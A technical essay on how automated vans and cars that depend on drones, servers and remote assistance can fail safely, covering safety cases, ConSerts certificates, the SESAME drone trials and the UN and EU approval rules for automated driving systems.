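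The last picture the car received is soon out of date. Suppose a cyclist rides along a side path and crosses the road 50 m ahead of where the car lost the video. The car reaches the crossing point 2.3 seconds after the loss, still moving at 57 km/h although it has been braking for most of that time. A cyclist at 5 m/s covers almost 12 m in that time, so the last picture may have shown the cyclist well away from the road, or not at all if a hedge was in the way.

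The car also needs time to detect that the video has stopped. If ten pictures normally arrive every second and the car waits until three are missing, it loses another 0.3 seconds. At 25 m/s this adds 7.5 m, so the drone has to show at least 82.5 m of clear road. A shorter wait reduces this distance by a few metres but makes the car brake for ordinary gaps in the radio link, which could annoy passengers and surprise the driver behind.

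### Keeping to the speed of the vehicle's own sensors

A company can avoid this danger by capping the vehicle's speed at what its own sensors support, which is 15 m/s in the example. The drone can still warn the car to slow down for a fallen tree beyond the bend, but the car can stop safely without the warning. Losing the drone then makes the ride somewhat less comfortable but doesn't require a lower speed limit.

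The cap also removes much of the benefit that might justify paying for a drone. Ten kilometres take 11 minutes and 7 seconds at 15 m/s, compared with 6 minutes and 40 seconds at 25 m/s. A company might allow the higher speed where walls or fences keep people and vehicles from entering from the side, because the last picture stays useful for longer there. Elsewhere, driving at the higher speed relies on nobody entering the road in the few seconds after the video stops.

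The van that has to pass a parked lorry on a narrow street needs more than a speed cap. At 5 m/s it can stop within 5 m, but it would then be standing in the oncoming lane. Before pulling out, it must check that it can finish the manoeuvre even if the drone fails partway through.

Under certain conditions, the 150 m of clear road in that example provides this assurance, because an oncoming car beyond it when the van sets off cannot reach the van before the pass is complete. One current, correct picture is then enough for the whole pass, so the van should normally continue if the drone's video freezes halfway.

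This fails if somebody pulls out of a driveway or drives too fast. At 70 km/h instead of 50, an oncoming car covers 156 m during the eight-second pass, and the van itself drives 40 m, so almost 200 m of road would have to be clear. The designers therefore have to base the distance on the fastest traffic they expect and exclude places where vehicles can enter from the side. Early in the pass, the van can also stop and reverse behind the lorry if nothing has pulled up behind it.

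### Adding a second link

Another remedy is a second connection. A link that is down 1% of the time would be down for six minutes in a ten-hour shift. If a vehicle had two such links and their failures were independent, both would be down at once only 0.01% of the time, or 3.6 seconds per shift.

Real links have some weaknesses in common. Reliability engineers often allow for this with a beta factor, β, the share of one component's failures that also disable the other. If each link fails with probability p, both are down with a probability of about

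P = β p + ((1 − β) p)²

With p = 1% and β = 10%, this gives 0.108%, or about 39 seconds per shift. The second link still removes most of the lost time, but the remainder is about 11 times what simple multiplication gives. Nearly all of it comes from shared causes, so a third link with the same weaknesses would hardly help.

Two SIM cards from different companies may still depend on the same mast, cable or electricity supply. Smith asks whether Waymo's cars can use several mobile networks and an alternative to mobile service. A satellite link would avoid a failed mast, but all the connections may still lead to the same server. If that server fails, the car loses the service even though its links still work.

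A second link would therefore have helped in Wuhan if the mobile connection had failed, but probably not if the fault was in Baidu's servers. An analyst quoted by Wang called for a review of redundancy in the onboard systems, the servers and the links. Duplicate servers need the same scrutiny as duplicate links, because servers that run the same software and receive the same faulty update can fail together.

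### A simple backup controller

A vehicle also needs a way to stop safely when its main computer fails. One option is a separate backup controller with its own power supply, a connection to the brakes and steering, and perhaps one radar sensor. This controller only has to stop the vehicle, not recognise traffic signs or plan a route, so engineers can keep its software small and test it much more thoroughly than the main system.

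In one possible design, the main computer calculates an emergency path several times a second, perhaps ending on the hard shoulder, and sends it to the backup. If the messages stop, the backup steers the vehicle along the last path it received and uses the radar to brake for anything in the way. With the values used earlier, stopping from 15 m/s takes 3.5 seconds, so the path does not have to stay valid for long.

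Reaching a lay-by 400 m away took 80 seconds in the earlier example, and other vehicles would move into the path in that time. The backup would therefore need to detect and predict traffic, which makes it more like the main computer and more likely to share its faults. A simple backup is easier to trust but will often leave the vehicle in a traffic lane. A company has to weigh that drawback against the extra software needed to reach a better place.

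A backup controller also doesn't take over if the main computer is working but is programmed to wait for a server, because the main computer keeps sending its messages. If Zhu is right about Wuhan, the cars needed a different rule for lost connections more than they needed another computer.

A false alarm from the backup would stop a healthy car, and a faulty update to the backup could cause that false alarm in the whole fleet at once. So it makes sense to update the backup rarely, in stages, and never at the same time as the main computer.

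### Giving up one function at a time

With staged loss of function, a car that loses a service stops doing only what it can no longer do safely. If it stopped completely whenever any service failed, losing even the least important connection could immobilise it. The table shows how staged loss of function might work for a delivery van that sometimes uses a drone.

| What has failed | What the van still does | What it gives up |
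|---|---|---|
| Dispatch server | Completes the current delivery | Accepting new deliveries |
| Drone's view | Drives at the speed its own sensors support | Passing where it cannot see far enough |
| Remote assistance | Continues on roads it can handle alone | Manoeuvres that need a person's approval |
| Satellite positioning | Finds its position from its map and sensors, and slows down | Routes with few landmarks |
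| Some of its own sensors | Drives slowly to the nearest safe stopping place | The rest of the trip |
| Main computer or most sensors | Stops at once under the backup controller | All further driving |

The right response also depends on how long the failure lasts. A van that loses remote assistance for two seconds on an open road does not need to react. After ten minutes without assistance, it should probably finish its delivery and park, because the next problem could leave it stuck. It should not start a manoeuvre that it may be unable to finish alone.

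Responding to a lost service in stages also makes jamming less effective. An attacker with a radio jammer can choose where to block a road if every van stops when its connection fails, but gains less if the vans only drive more cautiously.

The rules also have to work when the whole fleet follows them at once. If 1,000 cars lose the same server and all head for the nearest car park, they will block its entrance. The company can avoid this by storing a different stopping place on each car in advance. When the server returns, the cars should reconnect at random times over several minutes, because 1,000 simultaneous requests could overload it.

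All this gives engineers more to test. Five outside services that can each be available or unavailable produce 2⁵, or 32, combinations. Testing each combination still misses the changes between them, such as when the drone disappears while the van is alongside a lorry. Stopping the car after every failure leaves far fewer cases to test, which is probably part of that approach's appeal.

### When the drone has to leave

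The drone needs its own fallback. A car can stop and wait, but a drone uses energy to stay in the air. When it loses its command link, it may hover for a while, land or fly home, depending on how its operator has programmed it. Landing or flying home may be safest for the drone, but the vehicle then loses the drone's view.

A vehicle may lose a drone's view of the road ahead when it needs it most. Heavy rain can force the drone to land and also make the road slippery. If a car's braking falls from 5 to 2.5 m/s², it needs 137.5 m to stop from 25 m/s instead of 75 m. Multiplying the probability of losing the drone by the probability of a slippery road in a safety calculation would ignore their shared cause.

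A low battery is easier to handle, because the drone can warn the van in advance. If the van is already in the oncoming lane, the drone can stay until the van finishes passing. The pass takes eight seconds, about 0.5% of a 25-minute flight, so reserving energy for it shortens the flight very little.

A lost command link is harder to plan for. The drone may still send pictures to the van over a separate short-range radio, and staying in place would help the van. But the operator can no longer move the drone away from a rescue helicopter, so landing at once may be safer for other aircraft. The drone may have to land on the road, however, where it becomes an obstacle. The operator and the vehicle company therefore need to agree before the flight on how the drone will respond, including how many seconds it may wait for the van.

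No agreement helps if a motor fails or a gust throws the drone off course. Bad weather can also ground every drone in a city within minutes. Vans on narrow streets would then have to wait behind parked lorries, and if every van requested remote assistance, the agents could face a backlog like the one in San Francisco.

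## Arguing that a changing combination of machines is safe

A company that wants its vans to use drones has to show before the first trip that the combination is safe. Engineers usually do this with a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe in stated conditions. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) ties the argument to a particular application in a specified environment. This approach suits a vehicle that is complete when it leaves the factory, but the argument is harder to make if tomorrow's drone may have a different camera, new software, another owner or a slower network.

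### How a safety case is built

A safety case starts with a broad claim, which engineers divide into narrower ones until each can rest on a test, a calculation or an inspection. For the van behind the lorry, the broad claim might be that the van enters the oncoming lane only if it can finish passing. Part of the argument could look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The van knows whether 150 m of road are clear | Tests of how often the drone's detector misses cars | The drone flies at 25 m in daylight |
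| Passing takes no more than 8 seconds | Track tests with a full load | The van needs 40 m to pass |
| No oncoming car arrives in that time | Calculation from speed and distance | Traffic keeps to 50 km/h and there are no driveways |
| The van copes if the drone's video freezes | Simulations that cut the video at every point of the pass | Nothing blocks the van's way back |

The safety argument for the van depends on all four claims, so it is only as strong as the weakest one. The assumptions matter as much as the tests. A safety case for Waymo's cars that assumed remote agents would answer quickly would have looked sound until the San Francisco power cut.

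The old detector tests may no longer apply after the company replaces the drone or after a software update, and a drone from another company may come with no test results. After any such change, somebody has to find every claim that relied on the old evidence. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) cites research that found such upkeep to be largely manual, costly and prone to error.

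There may also be nobody who knows the whole system. *Using Models at Runtime to Address Assurance for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2015) explains that traditional safety methods rely on a complete understanding of a system and its environment, which engineers cannot yet get for open systems. Farm machinery makers ran into this problem years ago. A baler can control the speed and steering of the tractor that pulls it, even if another company built the tractor. The early products worked only in pairs that the two manufacturers had analysed together. Manufacturers can do that analysis for a few models, but not for every tractor and baler on the market.

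### What the main standards cover

Suppose again that the van pulls out in front of a cyclist because the drone's report showed an empty lane. The standard that applies depends on why the report was wrong.

If a fault in the van's electronics corrupted the report, the relevant standard is ISO 26262, *Road vehicles – Functional safety*. It covers malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems in series-production road vehicles, but not how well a system performs when nothing is broken. It does not cover a frozen camera on the drone, because the camera is not part of a road vehicle. Part 8 does cover interfaces with applications outside the standard's scope, so engineers can use it to address the connection between the drone and the van.

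ISO 21448, *Road vehicles – Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is the relevant standard if every part worked but a tree hid the cyclist. It covers hazards from insufficient performance and from gaps in the specification. Designers would leave such a gap if they let the drone send a list of cars without reporting which parts of the road it had seen.

If somebody falsified the report, that is a cybersecurity matter. ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles – Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), calls for a cybersecurity case, the counterpart of a safety case for attacks. The standard takes the perspective of a single item in a vehicle, such as the braking system. Engineers may consider external systems such as back-end servers, but the standard does not cover them. It therefore covers the van's signature check but not the operator's cloud account. Krzeszewski (2025), who helps lead the responsible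 working group, says in *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434* that the second edition will still exclude external systems but will clarify how they relate to the vehicle.

The two remaining standards deal with the automated vehicle as a whole. UL 4600, *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), requires a safety case for an "item", which can be a team of vehicles and includes any infrastructure, services and support processes that materially affect its safety. However, it requires little more than a plan for security, and it excludes risks that arise from how well a human operator drives or supervises the vehicle. ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles – Safety for automated driving systems* (2025), describes a layered safety case for an ADS. According to its table of contents, it has separate clauses on assumptions external to the ADS, on verifying them, and on managing changes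 once the vehicle is in service.

| Standard | Current edition | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | 2018 | A draft of Part 8 went to ballot on 14 October 2026 |
| ISO 21448 | 2022 | ISO began studying a working draft on 3 July 2026 |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | 2021 | Krzeszewski expected work to start in 2026 and last three years or more |
| UL 4600 | Third edition, March 2023 | – |
| ISO/TS 5083 | April 2025 | ISO marked it for revision in December 2025 |

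UL 4600 fits the van and its drone best, because the van's manufacturer can assess the drone's service as part of the item. But if another firm owns the drone, the manufacturer may never see how the drone's detector performed in tests, and would then have to rely on what that firm promises.

### Promises with conditions

Engineers can write such a promise as an assumption-and-guarantee contract. The contract has an assumption A about the surroundings or the inputs, and a guarantee G about the result. In *ScenicProver* (2025), a framework for verifying systems with learned components, a recorded run satisfies the contract if

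A ⇒ G

which means that G holds whenever A does. Suppose the drone's manufacturer guarantees a position error under 0.5 m as long as the wind stays below 8 m/s. If the wind reaches 12 m/s and the error grows to 2 m, the drone has not broken the contract, because the assumption was false.

A contract can therefore hold almost all the time and still be of limited use. The probability that it holds is

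P = 1 − P(A and not G)

Suppose the wind is below the limit 90% of the time, and the error is too large for 2% of that time. The contract then holds 98.2% of the time, because the drone can't break it when the wind is above the limit. But the van can count on an accurate view only 88.2% of the time. A buyer who asks only how often the drone breaks its contract will therefore overestimate how often the van can rely on the drone's view.

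The main benefit of contracts is that engineers can check each machine separately. In the method described in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), engineers verify each component against its own contract, then check that the guarantees of one component satisfy the assumptions of the next.

The paper also warns that this fails if the receiver interprets information differently from the sender. "Delay under 100 ms" could count from when the camera takes the picture or from when the drone sends it, and an error "under 0.5 m" could be a maximum or an average. Two companies can each meet the contract as they understand it while their machines interpret the same data differently.

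### Certificates that machines check while running

An ordinary contract is a document for engineers. In 2013, Schneider and Trapp published conditional safety certificates (ConSerts), a version that machines can evaluate during operation. Safety experts still examine and certify the argument in advance, but they leave some conditions open for the machines to check on each trip.

*Overture*, a guide from Fraunhofer IESE, a German research institute that develops the method, explains how to derive a ConSert from a safety case. The broad claim becomes a *guarantee* that the machine can offer to others. Where the argument relies on another machine, engineers write a *demand*. Facts known only during operation, such as a sensor's condition, become *runtime evidence*. Engineers then connect the demands and evidence with "and" and "or", so a guarantee may need every condition or any one of several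 alternatives.

The machines use the certificates in two stages. When they first meet, software checks whether their demands and guarantees are compatible in principle. A demand for position data only matches a guarantee for position data, and the guaranteed range must fall within the demanded one. A drone that guarantees an error of up to 0.3 m meets a demand for 0.5 m, but one that guarantees 0.8 m does not. The software also tracks units, so it cannot treat millimetres as metres.

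During operation, each machine repeatedly checks its own evidence and the guarantees it receives, then sends out the guarantees it can currently give. The software takes a majority vote over the latest readings to keep a short loss of signal from changing the result. The calculation is simple enough for a small processor, and Fraunhofer IESE ran it on a 64 MHz chip. It reports about 150 lines of fixed code plus 10 for each element of the certificate, so a certificate with 20 elements needs about 350 lines, which a person can review.

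All of this requires a common vocabulary. Fraunhofer IESE expects standards bodies to define the terms for each industry, and car and drone manufacturers would have to agree on shared terms.

### A drone, a car and a gust of wind

Consider the car on the country road, where hedges limit its own view to 30 m and its speed to 54 km/h. With a drone showing 75 m of clear road, it could drive at 90 km/h. Its designers demand a position error under 0.5 m and a delay under 100 ms before the car uses the longer view. An error of 0.5 m still leaves an oncoming car in the correct lane. The car's certificate has three levels:

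| What the drone guarantees | What the car may do |
|---|---|
| Error under 0.5 m and delay under 100 ms | Drive at up to 90 km/h using the drone's view |
| Error under 1 m and delay under 100 ms | Drive at up to 54 km/h, and slow down if the drone reports a hazard |
| Neither | Drive at up to 54 km/h using only its own sensors |

In calm air, the drone estimates its own position to within 0.1 m and its orientation to within 0.25°. For an object 80 m away, the orientation error contributes up to 0.35 m, so the total error is at most 0.45 m. This is within the 0.5 m limit, so the drone gives the guarantee and the car speeds up.

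Then a gust shakes the drone, leaving its orientation uncertain by 0.5°. This angle adds 0.70 m to the position error, bringing the total to 0.80 m. The drone withdraws its 0.5 m guarantee but can still offer 1 m. Its pictures arrive as promptly as before, but the car needs both guarantees for the higher speed, so it slows down. With the same brakes as before, it reaches 54 km/h after 2.5 seconds and 52.5 m, within the 75 m that the drone had already shown to be clear.

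The guarantee can take 0.2 seconds to lapse, because the system takes ten readings a second and uses a majority vote over three, so two readings must be bad. The pictures may also be 0.1 seconds old, bringing the total delay to 0.3 seconds, so the drone has to show the same extra 7.5 m of road as when its video stops. In gusty weather the guarantee might lapse and return every few seconds. Designers could keep the car from repeatedly braking and accelerating by requiring the guarantee to hold for 30 seconds before the car speeds up again.

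A delay under 100 ms is hard to guarantee. On the commercial 5G network in Sivas, described earlier, 5% of video frames took longer than 105 ms on the radio link and network alone. At ten frames a second, one frame is late every two seconds on average. If late frames occurred independently, a majority vote would still fail in about 0.7% of checks, or roughly once every 14 seconds. The private network in Trondheim is faster and leaves more margin below 100 ms.

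Sensor settings can also use up the time. For a safety laser scanner, Fraunhofer IESE calculates the response time as

t = (s + i) n + p

where s is the time for one scan, i an allowance for interference, n the number of scans the device evaluates before reporting, and p the processing time. With s = 30 ms, i = 0, n = 2 and p = 35 ms, the scanner responds in 95 ms. If an engineer raises n to 16 to avoid false alarms, the response takes 515 ms, and a guarantee of 100 ms is out of the question.

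### Trials with real robots

Researchers have tried ConSerts on factory robots, warehouse robots and teams of drones. In Fraunhofer IESE's main example, a robot arm picks parts out of boxes that a person brings to the same workbench. The arm's permitted speed depends on how quickly sensors can detect a person nearby, and a person must also confirm manually that the installation is approved. Schmidt, Reich and Sorokos automatically generated the monitoring software for such a certificate and showed that this was feasible in a robot-assisted manufacturing task. With Hitachi, Fraunhofer IESE applied the method to mobile warehouse robots, which would otherwise always have to operate under worst-case assumptions.

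The trial closest to a van with a drone comes from SESAME, an EU project that ran from January 2021 to December 2023. *Multi-Partner Project* (Nikolaou, Savva and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which combined field flights and simulations of three DJI drones searching an area for people. It did not include a ground vehicle.

Each drone's certificate had several levels of navigation, the best of which required an error under 0.5 m. If satellite positioning became unreliable, the drone could fall back on help from neighbouring drones, with an error under 0.75 m, or on other methods accurate to 1 m. The certificate combined the navigation level with the condition of the motors, battery and radio to determine whether the drone should continue, wait, return or land at once. Another certificate, for the whole mission, determined whether the other drones could take over that drone's work.

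In one test, a drone's battery overheated and its charge dropped from 80% to 40% after 250 seconds. Without SESAME's software, the drone flew back for a replacement, which took an estimated 60 seconds. With the software, it kept flying until the estimated probability of failure reached 0.9, at about 510 seconds, just as the mission ended. Availability rose from 80% to about 91%.

The improvement came from accepting more risk. Flying on until failure is 90% likely might be defensible over an empty field when lives are at stake, but not above a road. The test still shows that software can replace a fixed rule, such as "return if the charge drops suddenly", with a running estimate of the probability of failure. A company using drones above traffic would have to set a far lower limit and would probably gain less availability.

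Another test used drones to detect people. When the drones flew high, the software rated the uncertainty of the results above 90% and made them descend. Lower down, the uncertainty fell to about 75% and the accuracy rose to 99.8%. The paper does not give the accuracy for the higher flight, so the size of the gain is unknown. Because the uncertainty was still about 75% when the accuracy was 99.8%, the uncertainty score is not the probability of an error. It can trigger a descent, but an engineer could not use it as the error probability in a guarantee.

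In the third test, false messages pushed a drone off course. The security software detected them immediately, according to Nikolaou and colleagues, and the certificates switched the drone to a fallback in which a neighbouring drone located it by camera and guided it to a safe landing without satellite positioning. This is good evidence that a certificate can trigger a useful fallback, although the paper gives no rates for missed attacks or false alarms.

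SESAME also had partners in healthcare, infrastructure inspection, farming and manufacturing. CORDIS's *Secure and Safe Multi-Robot Systems*, the project's report to the EU, mentions "significant improvements" in the industrial evaluations but gives no figures. SnT's *The Era of Secure and Safe Multi-Robot Systems* reports that a team in Luxembourg ran preliminary tests in 2021 for drones that spray vineyards.

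### When the drone lies about its own accuracy

A compromised drone can send a false accuracy claim, such as "error under 0.5 m", as easily as a false list of cars. The car's software then checks its demands against this claim, counts them as met, and makes the car speed up.

SESAME makes security part of the certificate. A drone may give its satellite-based guarantee only if its security software has found no attack. That software compares alerts with attack trees, which are diagrams of the steps that lead to an attacker's goal. It works against an outsider who sends false messages, as in the trial, but less well against steps that are missing from the trees. An attacker who controls the drone's computer may also be able to suppress the alerts.

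*Model Based System Assurance Using the Structured Assurance Case Metamodel* (2019) argues that machines need access to the argument behind each other's guarantees, not just the guarantees themselves. A car could then reject a drone whose tests apply to an older software version. This would catch an uncompromised drone with outdated evidence, but a compromised one could send a valid argument together with false live readings.

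The car can also test the guarantee by comparing the two machines' positions for objects that both detect, and give up the higher speed if the positions differ by more than 0.5 m. Like the consistency checks described earlier, this does not work for objects that only the drone can see. Certificates are therefore much better at handling accidental failures, such as those caused by wind, than deliberate deception by a participant.

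### When the guarantee depends on a neural network

The drone in the example could calculate its position error from the accuracy of its instruments, but it has no such formula for whether its neural network will detect a cyclist. The 0.5 m guarantee does not cover missed objects, because an object with no reported position has no position error. The car's designers would also have to demand a limit on missed objects, and somebody would have to provide evidence that the drone meets it.

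*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) notes that existing contracts for perception assume a limit on the error and prove safety from that assumption. The proof applies only if the actual error stays within the limit. The paper proposes a probabilistic guarantee that engineers establish during design and check again where the system operates.

One way to get such a limit is conformal prediction. Engineers measure the error on n test examples, sort the errors from smallest to largest, and take the one at position

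k = (n + 1)(1 − α)

rounded up. The next error will be no larger than this with a probability of at least 1 − α. With 999 examples and α = 1%, k is 990. If the 990th error is 0.5 m, the engineers can promise an error of at most 0.5 m with 99% probability. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) criticises some earlier methods for relying on measured precision without a formal limit of this kind.

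The method is attractive because it makes no assumptions about how the network works, but 99% is low for a car. At ten pictures a second, an error rate of 1% means one bad picture every ten seconds on average. Since k cannot exceed n, guaranteeing an error rate of one in a million requires at least 999,999 examples, and consecutive pictures from the same flight are too similar to count separately. The new pictures also have to come from the same conditions as the examples. A limit calculated from pictures taken on dry summer days gives little assurance in November rain, and the rate at night can be much lower than an overall rate of 99%.

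Monitoring can help when conditions change. SESAME used SafeML, which compares recent camera pictures with the training pictures and lowers its confidence if they differ too much. DeepKnowledge, another SESAME tool, examines activity inside the network instead. Either tool might withdraw a guarantee when fog arrives. They are less likely to help when the network misses a cyclist on a familiar-looking street, because the picture as a whole looks normal.

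### More combinations than anyone can test

Suppose a delivery company's vans might have to work with ten models of drone, each with four software versions in use, and the company has five versions of its own van software and uses three mobile networks. That makes 10 × 4 × 5 × 3, or 600 combinations. Testing each combination for a week would take more than 11 years, and a new software version for one drone model would add 15 weeks. Holger Voos, who worked on SESAME in Luxembourg, told SnT that "you cannot test all of the possibilities".

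Contracts reduce the work because engineers test each part against its own contract. The example has 40 drone versions, five van versions and three networks, so engineers run 48 tests, and a new drone version adds only one. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* describes a tool that automates some of the paperwork by regenerating the affected arguments whenever a specification or a verification result changes, although a person still has to judge whether the tests were the right ones.

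The saving depends on whether the contracts cover every way in which the parts affect each other. A drone may keep its delay under 100 ms when tested alone but not when 20 drones share the same mast, much as Starlink struggled when the US Navy tried to control several vehicles at once. Two drones that confirm each other's reports may rely on the same server. ConSerts can deal with both problems, but only if engineers anticipate them and include the right conditions in the certificates. The drone can then measure its delay continuously and withdraw its guarantee when the delay is too long, and the machines can check whether the services they use share a component. That check works only if every company discloses what its service depends on.

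Some field tests of whole combinations therefore remain necessary. Engineers can choose the tests most likely to expose an omission, such as those with the heaviest network load, the strongest permitted wind or the loss of a guarantee mid-manoeuvre. They can be less selective when testing the certificate's logic, because ten yes-or-no inputs have only 1,024 combinations and a computer can quickly try them all.

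Another approach is to check what the vehicles are about to do, regardless of what their parts' contracts guarantee. In *CoSafe* (2026), automated vehicles send their planned paths and sensor features to a roadside unit, which returns a safer path to any vehicle it flags as unsafe. This might catch a dangerous interaction that no contract covers. But the vehicles then follow outside directions, so a fault or an intruder in the roadside unit could misdirect every vehicle within its range.

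## Road-vehicle approval and remote support

A company with a sound safety case still needs legal permission to put its vans on the road. Vehicle law deals mainly with the vehicle and its manufacturer, but these vans also rely on a drone, a server and perhaps a remote worker. How closely regulators examine this outside support varies by country.

### Two ways to bring a vehicle to market

The EU uses *type approval*, in which an authority examines a vehicle design before the manufacturer may sell it. The manufacturer can then build any number of matching vehicles under that certificate. In the United States, manufacturers themselves declare that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards (*self-certification*). The regulator, NHTSA, can investigate after the sale and order a recall.

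Type approval lets an authority ask about the drone before anyone is at risk, but it works best for designs that do not change. Under self-certification, a company can change its drone supplier immediately, and the regulator may not learn of the change until after an accident.

A 1958 UN treaty lets countries recognise each other's type approvals. As the European Commission (2025) explains in a legislative proposal, EU manufacturers can follow one set of rules and know that the other parties will accept the resulting approvals. The United States is party to a separate 1998 treaty, under which governments agree on global technical regulations and then decide how to put them into their own law.

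### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted UN Regulation No. 185 for countries with type approval and, under a separate 1998 treaty, Global Technical Regulation No. 26. The two have the same technical requirements, according to *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), an explainer from the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT.

Under the official notification from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July 2026, the treaty's parties have six months to object to Regulation No. 185. It takes effect at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027, unless more than one-fifth of them object. A country can also accept the regulation but decline to apply it from that date. The estimate in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* that the rules would enter into force in about a month was therefore wrong for this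 regulation. The global regulation had no such waiting period because the vote itself established it, but it binds no manufacturer until a country adopts it into national law.

Both instruments require the manufacturer to run a safety management system, a set of audited procedures covering the ADS from development to use on the road. The manufacturer must also test the ADS in simulation, on a track and in traffic, and present a safety case. Once the vehicles are in service, the manufacturer must monitor them, report safety-relevant events to the authority and learn from those events. Each vehicle needs a data recorder.

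The rules contain few numbers. The ADS must drive at least as safely as a competent human driver, and its driving "shall not cause a collision". However, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis by the US law firm Sidley, notes that the global regulation sets no quantitative performance requirements and prescribes no technology. The working group's Japanese co-chair said that the drafts rely more on management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass-or-fail tests, according to *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that summarises UN vehicle documents.

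This flexibility helps a company that wants to use a drone. The ADS has to detect and respond to relevant objects, and a manufacturer could argue that the ADS may use a drone's camera to detect an oncoming car. But each authority then has to decide for itself how often that camera may fail, and two authorities could reach different answers from the same evidence.

Mutual recognition adds a difficulty, because an authority may approve the van based on a drone service and a mobile network in its own country, and other countries would then have to recognise the approval even if their networks are slower. When Switzerland asked whether authorities in receiving countries also have the powers that the draft gives to approval authorities, the British representative replied that only the authority granting the approval has them. The working group has listed a review of mutual recognition as a future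 topic.

### Lost connections and unsafe stops

The same list, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), includes remote assistance and connectivity among the items that the first versions do not address. Manufacturers therefore have general duties but no specific rules on how old a drone's images may be or how long a link may be down. They must set these limits themselves and justify them in the safety case.

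If a vehicle cannot safely continue without its connection, it has to reach a mitigated risk condition, the UN's term for a minimal risk condition. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposal for the official guidance, explains that the rules state when this is necessary, but not how the vehicle gets there or where it stops. The vehicle should come to a full stop with its parking brake on and perhaps its hazard lights flashing, a description that the cars stopped in the fast lanes of Wuhan would mostly fit.

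SAE, the engineering association behind the levels of driving automation, has proposed that a vehicle without a human fallback must also aim to stop in a safe, legal place after leaving its operational design domain (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS guidance and interpretation*, 2026). SAE also pointed out that the text does not require a manufacturer to report a stop in an unsafe place (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). An authority might therefore never learn from the reports how often vehicles fail to stop in a safe, legal place.

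The UN rules also cover unreasonable disruption to traffic. British guidance on this point accepts ordinary delays, such as waiting to turn across oncoming traffic. It is less clear whether the rule would have applied to the San Francisco stoppage, because much of the harm came from hundreds of cars stopping on the same evening. An authority that examines one vehicle at a time could find a two-minute pause at a dark junction reasonable.

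### Nineteen references to "remote"

On 24 April 2026, two months before the vote, WMG, a department of the University of Warwick, asked for the draft of Regulation No. 185 to distinguish remote monitoring, assistance and intervention, and to state which of them it covers. According to WMG's proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Remote Support for Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the draft contained 19 references to "remote", but the only such term it defined was "remote termination". WMG offered definitions developed alongside a forthcoming ISO document on the subject.

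*Automated vehicle safety reforms*, by Australia's National Transport Commission, distinguishes remote assistance from remote monitoring, which includes checking on the vehicle and advising its passengers.

The UN adopted its regulation without settling the matter of remote support. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) lists the final changes before the vote. These corrected numbering and revised passages on fallback and data recording, but the list includes no new definitions of remote support. Discussion then moved to the guidance document, which helps authorities interpret the rules but cannot add obligations.

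An early version of the guidance said that the working group had not agreed on definitions. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a summer 2026 proposal replaced this with a statement that the regulation's two terms, "remote intervention" and "remote interaction", were never meant to differ. Both cover cases where the ADS needs support with tactical functions but still performs the entire driving task.

That wording is hard to apply, because tactical functions are part of the driving task. In Austin, the remote agent's wrong answer about the school bus arguably settled a tactical decision. If so, the Waymo car did not perform the entire task. This could have serious consequences for the agent, because the global regulation, as Newly Possible's *Automated Driving Roles* notes, defines a driver as a human user who performs part or all of the driving task. A lawyer could argue that the agent fits this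 definition, if the agent counts as a user.

The group also agreed, as a compromise, to give no guidance on reporting cases in which a vehicle needed remote interaction to get through a situation (GlobalAutoRegs lists the entry as "N/A"). Manufacturers may therefore count these cases differently, and figures that can't be compared would be only slightly more useful than the silence of the companies that Senator Markey questioned.

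GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* reports a guidance proposal to let manufacturers rely on remote staff when a police officer directs a vehicle to pull over or move out of the way. A vehicle designed this way depends on its connection in an emergency, when mobile networks may be overloaded.

Binding definitions could take years. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group is expected to produce intermediate drafts by January 2028 and final drafts by January 2029 under its next mandate. Its first meeting under that mandate is due to start in The Hague on 7 December 2026.

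### What the EU asks about the world outside the vehicle

The EU already has its own regulation for fully automated vehicles, 2022/1426, which the European Commission last amended in March 2026. It is more explicit than the UN rules about outside help. In the application for approval, the manufacturer must describe "vehicle-external functions", such as servers and off-board infrastructure, and the conditions in which the vehicle calls a remote operator. A manufacturer whose van needs a drone would therefore have to declare that dependence. Connectivity problems are also among the critical scenarios used to assess an ADS.

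The remote operator can confirm a manoeuvre, change the route or request an emergency stop. After an emergency stop, the operator can also request that the vehicle move to a better place at no more than 6 km/h, with the ADS still driving. At that speed, the vehicle in the earlier example would take four minutes to reach the lay-by 400 m away, and about 80 vehicles would come up behind it in a lane carrying 1,200 an hour. Tesla's remote-driving tool would not fit this role, because the operator "shall not drive".

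*Automated vehicles* (2026), a paper on leaving the minimal risk condition, states that manufacturers must provide camera views of the cabin and the surroundings if their safety concept includes a remote operator. It also states that a stopped vehicle may set off again only after its own checks, an operator or both have confirmed that the cause of the stop is gone. If a manufacturer required an operator to confirm every restart, a server failure that stopped 1,000 cars would produce 1,000 requests when the server came back.

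The 2026 amendment also requires the manufacturer to have arrangements, such as contracts or clear interfaces, with every organisation involved in developing, building or deploying its ADS, expressly including service providers. For automated parking, the manufacturer alone is responsible for compliance, whatever third parties do. An authority can therefore hold one company to account, and that company has a strong reason to demand the drone firm's test results.

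Under the regulation, manufacturers can register no more than 1,500 vehicles of a type per year in the EU, so a fleet of 3,000 identical robotaxis, about the size of Waymo's, would take two years to register. The amendment opened the way to unlimited numbers only for automated parking. The European Commission (2025) has issued several interpretation documents since 2024 to help authorities apply the rules, including one on remote management.

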